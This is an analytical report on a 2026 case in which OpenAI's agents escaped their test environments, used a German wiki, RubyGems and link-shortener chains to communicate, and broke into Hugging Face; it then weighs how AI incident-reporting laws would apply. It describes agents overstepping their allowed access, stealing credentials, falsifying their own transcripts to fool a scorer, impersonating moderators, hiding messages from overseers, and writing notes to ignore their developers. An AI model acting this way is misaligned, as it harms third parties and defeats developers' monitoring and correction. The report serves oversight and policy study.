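| JFrog | A vulnerability report, July 6 | A flaw in its product | None known |
| Hugging Face, in July | Break-in, July 11–13 | AI agents of unknown origin | Law enforcement; the public, July 16 |

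### Whether it was one pattern

The evidence doesn't support reading the table as the story of a single group of agents that practiced on RubyGems before attacking Hugging Face. collusion.wiki treats the agents on the wiki as probably a different swarm from the one on the package server. The wiki agents were looking up facts on the web, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing security tests. The RubyGems agents seem closer to those on the wiki. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that the May 13 probing was part of the July attack, even though the target was the same.

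The evidence for a shared disposition is better. Agents in several separate runs met a restriction, looked for somewhere they could write, and used what they found to get around it. The timing is also suggestive. The RubyGems flood began on May 11, the researchers saw the first attempt to edit a public wiki the same day, and the first note on the package server came on May 12.

OpenAI's later review of its training records supports the same conclusion. It found that agents sometimes received a reward for getting what they needed through tools they weren't supposed to use, and that this kind of probing increased during at least one training run. Tasks that the agents couldn't solve made the probing worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

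Wiedermann-Möller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the behavior in May. Stopping the agents that probed Hugging Face wouldn't have prevented it, since they don't seem to have taken part later. But the research agents that built the new board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the forbidden internet access were available. His argument is therefore somewhat plausible if OpenAI would have responded by changing the training. If staff had only blocked one more route to the internet, the agents might soon have found another, judging by the July repair.

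People outside OpenAI probably could not have seen the pattern at the time from one site's records. RubyGems had junk packages, the wiki had junk pages and Hugging Face had valid logins, all of which are common on such sites for reasons unrelated to AI agents. The letters "oai" and the agents' own statements about where they came from were the best available clues, but somebody would have had to compare the sites first.

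OpenAI could see much more because it had direct records of the agents, including their chain of thought. According to its own review, the agents often said explicitly there that they were trying to deceive the scorer. But before July, OpenAI monitored research runs less closely than employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company developed this monitoring after it knew what to look for, and it hasn't said how many false alarms the monitoring would have raised.

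The transcripts may also not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs given to its monitors and graders. The two findings may concern different logs. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the disguises were aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, and the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning.

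### How much of it was structural secrecy

The week between the break-in and July 20 fits Vaughan's idea well, since the two companies failed to connect their parts of the record even while talking to each other. Hugging Face had announced its part publicly, and OpenAI, by its own account, didn't yet know it had any evidence to withhold. RubyGems fits too, if OpenAI's staff did learn about the flood from outsiders.

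The wiki is a more doubtful example of structural secrecy. If OpenAI's staff read the agents' posts in June, the administrator remained unaware because nobody told him or her, and no complicated structure is needed to explain that. The staff may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may equally have seen a dead website with some junk on it and thought no more about it. Nobody has published anything that would settle this. Whether a law required OpenAI to report any of these events is a separate question.

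OpenAI had two different internal failures. The responders misread the situation when they made their decision on June 27. A record from RubyGems or the wiki might have changed their minds, because knowing that agents had already been posting on outside websites would have given them less reason to think that the behavior was confined to one test. By July 6 the problem was closer to what Vaughan described at NASA. When the tests resumed, leaders did not know what a team had seen in May or what the on-call staff had worked out in June.

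The June decision may not have been as bad as it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts its responders handled that month, or how many other agents behaved strangely during a test without causing trouble. Wijk and colleagues mostly covered July 7 to 13, and their scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's handling of the investigation. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account, and on whatever the agents left on other people's websites, for the weeks when an earlier response could have made the most difference.

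## August to October 2026: how investigators joined the records

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research published a separate one. Neither report covered the agents on the German wiki or the May flood at RubyGems. Within a month, people with no access to OpenAI had reported on both incidents, and one group had recovered tens of thousands of pieces of code and data from the attack on Hugging Face.

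### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had by far the best access of any outsiders. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, spoke with nine of its researchers and worked from transcripts that included the chain of thought. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

OpenAI had begun launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks on July 7. The team found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

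The review covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. METR had previously described what such an investigation could cover. The agreed scope excluded whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI set the terms. The narrow scope was defensible, since one week of activity turned out to need three visits, but it excluded the broader pattern, which other websites most needed to know about.

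The team's first report used much less evidence than its last. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had helped without breaking in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had touched the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit, and they had originally planned only one.

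The investigators also checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts had gaps and covered only a bit over 90% of it. This matching, known as record linkage, was feasible because OpenAI held both the board and the transcripts. Matching these records to another company's would have been harder, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct.

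No human could have read everything in six days, so the team used AI agents to search the material. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The team can't rule out that the analysis agents lied. Wijk and colleagues also misread the records. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one coordinating hundreds of others.

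OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the team's private report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their findings. An evaluator with a standing right of access would probably have less reason to worry about this.

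### How agents falsified their own transcripts

An agent sends commands to the software around it, which runs them and returns the output. The transcript records both the commands and the output. Some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers, the isolated spaces in which they worked, and replaced part of this software. The transcript could then show one command while the machine ran a different one. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

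At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain falsified actions like this. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify the answers they got by cheating. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. A false belief about monitoring therefore led to much of the tampering.

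An agent had to set up the technique through actions that did appear in the transcript, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent managed to change earlier entries. Every falsification they found was a small and obvious test. A careful one would have been harder to spot, and the team can't rule out that it missed some, so the 7% is a minimum for the share of transcripts affected. The share of individual actions affected was presumably far smaller.

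This weakens the assumption, behind most proposals for sharing logs, that an honest company's complete records are accurate. OpenAI attested that it had handed over unredacted transcripts, but some of them were still wrong about what the agents had done. The best protection is a record that the agent couldn't access. If a transcript shows a harmless command when Hugging Face's server logged an attack from the same machine, the mismatch reveals the falsification. A second company's log is therefore useful even if the first company's has no gaps. Chain of thought can also help, because these agents made little effort to disguise it, though a future agent that expected people to read its reasoning might do so.

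The names on messages were also unreliable. Agents on OpenAI's board had enough trouble with impersonation that they eventually developed a way to sign messages cryptographically. According to collusion.wiki, agents on the German wiki impersonated the site's moderators.

### Four discoveries from public traces

The wiki report came out on September 4. Its researchers had no access to the agents' chain of thought and couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They published their data and encouraged others to analyze it. Three days later, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the agents were its own. By September 9, six groups of independent investigators had found more than ten other websites the agents had used to communicate, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's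 *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller provided the first lead on RubyGems, which Kitts and colleagues followed up in a report published on September 11. They worked from the public packages and conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They found the letters "oai" in package names and a contact address that began with "openai", which was no harder to fake than the names. Willison was more convinced by the overlap with the wiki, because the packages fetched similar kinds of pages using similar tricks. By then OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, which made it possible to identify the source of the packages by comparison.

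Kitts and colleagues also traced the earliest package to May 5, three days before the first event in OpenAI's August report. In that event, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break out through the company's package server.

Wiedermann-Möller then discovered the two hijacked Hugging Face accounts. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries the full Reuters report, adds that two outside experts reviewed the evidence. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, thought the activity matched the agents' known behavior "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx, a co-author of the wiki and RubyGems reports, agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Both judged by resemblance, which is weaker evidence than a matching transcript, but OpenAI didn't dispute the attribution.

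The fourth discovery began on September 11, when three people at a startup called Parse learned that agents from the wiki swarm had tried to use their product in June. They searched public services that scan web links, because they thought the agents might have used those too. One scan listed a dozen links from a link-shortening site. Each link led to a piece of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. They followed the chain, decoded the text and got a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. They found a reference to OpenAI's package server in a second chain.

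Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, explains what the links were for. The agents could load web addresses but couldn't send data to a site in the usual way, so they hid small pieces of code in the addresses. They then had a screenshot service open the resulting pages, which ran the code in the service's browser. They created almost a million links. Parse's staff and their collaborators scanned millions of addresses from the days of the attack and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data, some encrypted with keys the agents had left in other chains.

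Hugging Face confirmed on September 21 that the material matched its own findings. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it hadn't known about this list, which had been public for more than two months. The credentials in the links no longer worked, because Hugging Face had revoked them in July. The discovery therefore added little to the company's defense, but other people could now study the attack without relying on either company.

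The Parse team was following the wiki swarm when, largely by luck, it found traces of what was probably a different swarm.

| Investigation | Records it used | What it couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry at OpenAI, August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts with chain of thought; 1.2 million message-board entries | May and most of June; how OpenAI handled the incident |
| German wiki, September 4 | About 18,000 posts; edit history | Chain of thought; whether it was training or testing |
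| RubyGems, September 11 | Public packages | Chain of thought; whether attempts to steal access keys worked |
| Hugging Face accounts, reported September 17 | Traces of two hijacked accounts | Chain of thought; what the agents hoped to achieve |
| Link shortener, September 25 | More than 80,000 reassembled pieces | Chain of thought; pieces nobody had decoded |

The inquiry inside OpenAI could explain why agents had acted, but only for about a week of their activity. The outside researchers could follow agents across months and websites but had to guess at their reasons. Kitts and colleagues say they don't know why the agents chose RubyGems. But the outside researchers used public pages to answer, within three weeks, much of the question about a broader pattern that the August inquiry had left out.

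Investigators could join the records only where a site happened to keep a public history. The wiki saved old edits, and the link shortener kept its links working. A private company such as the timber wholesaler in the bookkeeping example keeps its logs private, so nobody browsing the web would find the agent's login. The public discoveries probably overrepresent agents that posted things and underrepresent those that used a password and left no public trace.

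### OpenAI's search of its own records

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes during training, and one that searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. An unreleased model had written instructions into summaries for its own later use, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In two cases, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. OpenAI also set itself deadlines for future disclosures.

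More disclosures followed in the next ten days. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that agents had leaked online. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review had been slower than the company would have liked.

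OpenAI prioritized notifying organizations whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It also began to count what it calls "agent spam", posts that agents leave on other people's sites and that somebody has to clean up. The wiki's administrator had spent part of June cleaning up such posts. A security team would have no obvious reason to record them as incidents, which might partly explain why OpenAI had told the administrator nothing.

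By October 1, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and expected the review to take months, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe case it had found. Much of the increase from "dozens" to more than 100 may be a difference in wording. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that the larger figure covers notifications sent by September 26, the day the news report of "dozens" appeared. The number of notifications may also differ from the number of incidents, since one organization could have had several incidents.

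OpenAI needed outsiders to find activity that was in its own logs. Willison, writing about RubyGems, saw two possibilities, both bad in his view: either the company still couldn't find the attack in its records, or it knew and chose not to tell the maintainers. Reuters' sources support the first, since they say OpenAI's staff learned about RubyGems from outsiders. Nobody had labeled the relevant transcripts as an attack, and 50 petabytes is a lot to search without knowing what to look for. A small record from an affected outsider can make logs of that size usable. A report from RubyGems, for example, would have supplied a date and a list of package names.

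Difficulty searching may explain RubyGems but be a poor explanation for the wiki. People who were probably OpenAI staff visited the wiki in June, and Claims Journal reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public.

### What other developers reported

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* reports that a configuration mistake had given the models internet access during security tests, and that they breached three organizations. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. OpenAI's disclosure had given Anthropic a reason to search records it already had, without any transfer of data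 between the two companies.

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, according to Mills' unnamed sources. The figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm. Anthropic had also commissioned an outside safety organization to examine its models' behavior.

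The number of escape attempts is easier to interpret alongside the number of test runs. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. Mills' sources say that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a count in the tens of thousands is compatible with a low rate. It is also compatible with a high rate in some particular kind of task.

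These disclosures concern OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can't be used to compare either company with Google or Meta. METR's earlier collection of incidents had the same imbalance. Outsiders can't tell a developer that has searched its old test runs and found nothing from one that hasn't searched.

### Whether catching the May activity would have prevented the July attack

Wiedermann-Möller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by catching the May 13 activity. Von Arx similarly called that activity a clear warning sign that could have helped prevent the breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event in its August report.

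The reply doesn't address prevention, because the disclosure came more than a month after the attack. It also only partly answers the question of openness, because the report's account of that day omits the hijacked accounts and malformed files. Someone who had read only the report would have pictured an agent looking for data and seen no sign that anything was testing Hugging Face's defenses.

OpenAI has conceded only that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Claims Journal reports this as "should have", a stronger admission than OpenAI made. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further and says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The record supports that description for late May and June, when staff saw agents breaking the rules and allowed the work to continue.

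That record also counts against the prevention claim. Wiedermann-Möller's argument depends on OpenAI noticing the May 13 activity, understanding it and responding in a way that would have changed what happened in July. The activity would have been difficult to notice because OpenAI had given agents in that training run permission to read the internet, so a visit to Hugging Face broke no rule in itself. Understanding it would have been harder still, and even the repair in early July held for only about two days. If there were tens of thousands of odd events across the industry and only one break-in on this scale, a single event in May was weak evidence that a major attack was coming.

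A warning to Hugging Face might have done more than another internal alert. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens on May 13 and again on May 26. On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 more users in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and passed them to other agents. If OpenAI had reported the pattern in May, Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for exposed credentials and revoked them, which would have closed the route the agents took. That might only have delayed the agents. Others were trying to open new accounts that day, though Hugging Face had been rejecting some of them as bots, and the first step of the attack seems to have needed little more than an account that could upload a dataset.

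## What AI incident laws require to be reported, and to whom

California has had an AI incident law since January 2026. It didn't require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face in May, and a state official concluded that it didn't require a report on the July break-in either. New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws, and the European Union has its own rules. The texts of these laws show how much incident evidence would reach a government office if every company complied.

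### Five sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing falls outside the law, however capable it is. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold and the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on one template.

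The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, mostly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
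| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Other governmental entities |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
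| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Companies that supply the systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | European Commission; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
| EU code of practice, in use since August 2025 | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | European AI Office | Foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

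In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois act contains the 72-hour rule, but the Illinois sharing list comes from the engrossed bill, an earlier version. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the act's duties don't begin until 2028.

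None of the three states' public summaries is due yet. California's emergency office must produce its first on January 1, 2027, and New York's office on January 1, 2028. The engrossed Illinois bill sets January 1, 2029 for the first summary there. Each summary will contain only anonymized and combined information, so readers may be able to count incidents but can't match one to a record held by someone else.

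The first California summary may have little in it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the news site Mission Local. An office that receives no reports can't easily tell whether companies had no incidents to report or didn't report them.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

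The three states count four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
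- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the break-in shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The first three categories require actual harm of a kind that nobody has reported. That leaves the fourth, under which a developer must report only if all three of its elements are present.

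The first element is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might simply have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done.

The evidence for this element is stronger now. Wijk and colleagues reported in August that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, mostly because they expected OpenAI's scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, but the definition concerns deception used "to subvert" monitoring, which seems to describe a purpose, so the agents' mistaken belief might not matter. A lawyer for the developer could answer that the falsifications were small tests and that the agents hardly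 disguised their reasoning.

The second element requires the deception to happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the wording excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that, and Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better.

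The third element is the hardest to establish. The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both, but the risk must also be of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena think an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of that. They also point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, so it is unclear how large an increase in risk counts as material.

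They concluded that the laws might not cover the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, was firmer, telling the August 10 hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The findings about falsified transcripts came out 16 days later, but they bear mainly on the first element and would not necessarily change his answer.

The developer also makes this judgment before the state does. If it decides that one element is missing, it sends nothing, and the emergency office has no report to review. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is meant to establish things like whether a model was deceptive or an event pointed to greater danger, so it makes little sense to require developers to know the answers before they report.

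### What a report would have added

Even if the break-in had been reportable, the law might not have made it public sooner. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced this the next day. California's deadline would have fallen on August 4, and a 72-hour deadline on July 23.

An earlier reporting trigger might have made a difference. OpenAI's responders recognized on July 5 that someone had taken over the company's package server. If OpenAI had had to report that within 72 hours, a state office would have known by July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But a short notice about one company's server wouldn't have given the office a reason to warn Hugging Face. The office would have needed to ask follow-up questions and get quick answers, and SB 53's reporting provisions don't give it a specific power to demand records.

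The required report is also short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. The report doesn't have to include the times, network addresses or account names needed to match it to another party's record. Arnold and Llerena list questions it would probably leave unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before.

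California has other ways to get this information. Mission Local reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in. Such an investigation can establish much more than an incident report, but it starts only after someone learns there is something to investigate.

### Why most near misses don't count

A definition based on harm almost always excludes near misses. If the agents had reached Hugging Face's login page and failed to get in, there would have been even less to report. The EU's definition has the same limit. Sidhu and colleagues note that it is based primarily on harm that has already happened. They list its triggers as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

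Only the fourth category in SB 53 can cover an event before anyone is hurt, and its last element excludes most such events. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) makes the reporting system sound broader, describing it as a way to track "severe or high-risk events".

The wording also excludes the scattered pattern, in which many companies each see one small event, because a catastrophic risk has to arise from "a single incident". If a model uses other people's passwords at 500 companies, no single case comes near the threshold, and the text doesn't require anyone to add them together. The deception clause wouldn't cover these cases either, because it applies only to deception of the developer. The bookkeeping agent that logged in as a wholesaler's employee deceived the wholesaler, and perhaps the bookkeeper.

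The EU code comes closer to covering events like the break-in. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting them, and OpenAI has signed it. But "serious" leaves room for judgment, and it would be hard to call a model's posts on an abandoned wiki a serious breach. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the July incident, but that statement doesn't establish whether the European AI Office was one of them.

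The states could also learn of some near misses from summaries of risk assessments. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer that treated its agents' escapes in May and June as part of such an assessment would have to summarize the result. But the duty applies only to assessments the company makes, and a summary can omit the individual events.

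### Parties with no duty to report

All the state duties fall on the company that trained the model. In the bookkeeping example, the software company has the transcript, the cloud provider may have the text, and the wholesaler has the login record. None of them would have to report anything under the three laws.

Even a cloud provider that trains its own frontier models has to report only incidents involving those models. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS keeps the text of some Claude sessions and Anthropic doesn't receive it. If something went wrong in one of those sessions, Anthropic, not AWS, would have to report it, even though AWS has the transcript. Anthropic's deadline wouldn't begin until it learned enough about the incident from someone else.

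The EU rules go somewhat further, requiring a business that uses a high-risk system to tell the supplier and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. But a bookkeeping agent that matches invoices probably isn't a high-risk system.

People outside the developer can report voluntarily. California's emergency office, Cal OES, has a web page titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that links to a portal where the public can report incidents confidentially. New York and Illinois must set up similar channels. In all three states, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

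The form may discourage people from reporting, because it includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The wholesaler saw only a valid password used from an unfamiliar address, so it couldn't say that a frontier model was involved, let alone that the model had deceived its developer. RubyGems would have had the same difficulty in May, when its maintainers thought they were dealing with spam.

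Other reporting channels have fewer requirements. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but this helps only if the person knows whose model was involved. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but most people who clean up spam or reset a password have no reason to think of it. SB 53 also protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection doesn't cover a software company's engineer who finds a strange transcript.

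These voluntary reports could matter a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This suggests that a system relying on developers' own monitoring would miss many incidents. However, the study covered production incidents in general, many of them presumably ordinary faults, so the share for misbehaving agents could be quite different.

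### Several offices with parts of one event

Because the three states define a qualifying incident the same way, a developer that has one would usually send much the same report to each. This creates duplicate reports more than partial accounts, which are more likely when different parties report the same event.

Suppose that in 2027 the timber wholesaler, in Illinois, reports the suspicious login to the Illinois agency, while an employee of the software company, in California, tells the California office about the transcript. The developer reports nothing. California may pass its report to its own legislature, governor and state agencies, and to the federal government. Illinois may pass its report to the equivalent Illinois bodies and to the federal government. Only the federal government is clearly allowed to receive both reports, and no federal office has a legal duty to compare them.

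New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include other states such as California, but California has no clear authority to share its own reports with New York. California's list of recipients is written as a permission, so a court might not treat it as a ban on sharing with anyone else. But California officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report, and a cautious official would probably withhold it.

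The quarterly summaries are harder to share. California and Illinois limit access to officials who need to know, and neither state includes the summaries in its list of what can be shared. New York allows its office to pass them on. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing because summaries of internal use may be the best source of information about national security threats, which states are poorly equipped to handle. Evidence of agents misbehaving inside a developer, like OpenAI's from May and June, would most likely arrive in these summaries.

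Other laws divide the evidence further. Hugging Face reported a crime to the police, and California requires hacked companies to disclose breaches of personal data. Police and privacy officials might each hold an accurate account of a break-in that doesn't mention an AI agent. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under confidentiality agreements.

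### The case for keeping the duties narrow

After the break-in, a spokesperson for the California office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There are good reasons to limit reporting. Writing reports takes time, often from staff who are still trying to stop the incident. Agencies may also receive more reports than they can use. If 30,000 reports arrived in a year, in line with the tens of thousands of incidents Mills' sources described, reading them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Investigating even a tenth of them properly would take far more time.

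Arnold and Llerena accept that the burden of reporting matters but think the current laws get the balance wrong. A report that needs only a date and a few sentences takes little effort, so it can have a low threshold, with the high threshold kept for more demanding disclosures. They suggest regular reports for most events and a bare notice during an emergency, with details later. Regular reports would also suit repeated small events, especially if developers had to include the number of runs.

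Confidentiality is a weaker reason for a narrow reporting trigger. All three states already exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that publishing the reports could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. A wider reporting duty would mean that states hold more confidential information, which is a security risk, but it wouldn't by itself make that information public.

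The most difficult objection is that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. California's deadline begins when a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only by reviewing old test sessions. A company that expected each discovery to create a legal duty might review fewer sessions, and a broader definition of an incident would make this worse. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by not checking, and they would let companies combine and anonymize some reports. These changes would probably help, but anonymized reports would be harder to match with anyone else's records.

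The voluntary system has a similar problem. Companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet, so OpenAI may have faced scrutiny that less open competitors avoided. A stricter law would bind those competitors too, which may help explain why OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law.

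Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the general dilemma as a choice between locking in bad rules by acting too early and leaving people exposed by waiting. They regard SB 53 as a first step and say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York has more room to adjust without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

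### Bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals of late 2026 is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major ones as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which could give states a single federal office to send reports to. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see near misses that companies didn't have to report, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

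A federal system could also reduce what the states receive. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to the state. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

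## How pooled reporting has worked in aviation, medicine, cars and cybersecurity

AI incident laws are too new to show whether collecting reports in one place reveals patterns nobody could see before. Aviation has pooled reports for five decades, and medicine, car safety and cybersecurity have done so for years. Official investigators have examined some of the failures closely. Pooling has sometimes helped, but regulators had the warning signs and didn't act on them before a fatal air collision in 2025, and for years before the recall of a car part linked to more than 110 deaths.

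### A reporting system that pilots would use

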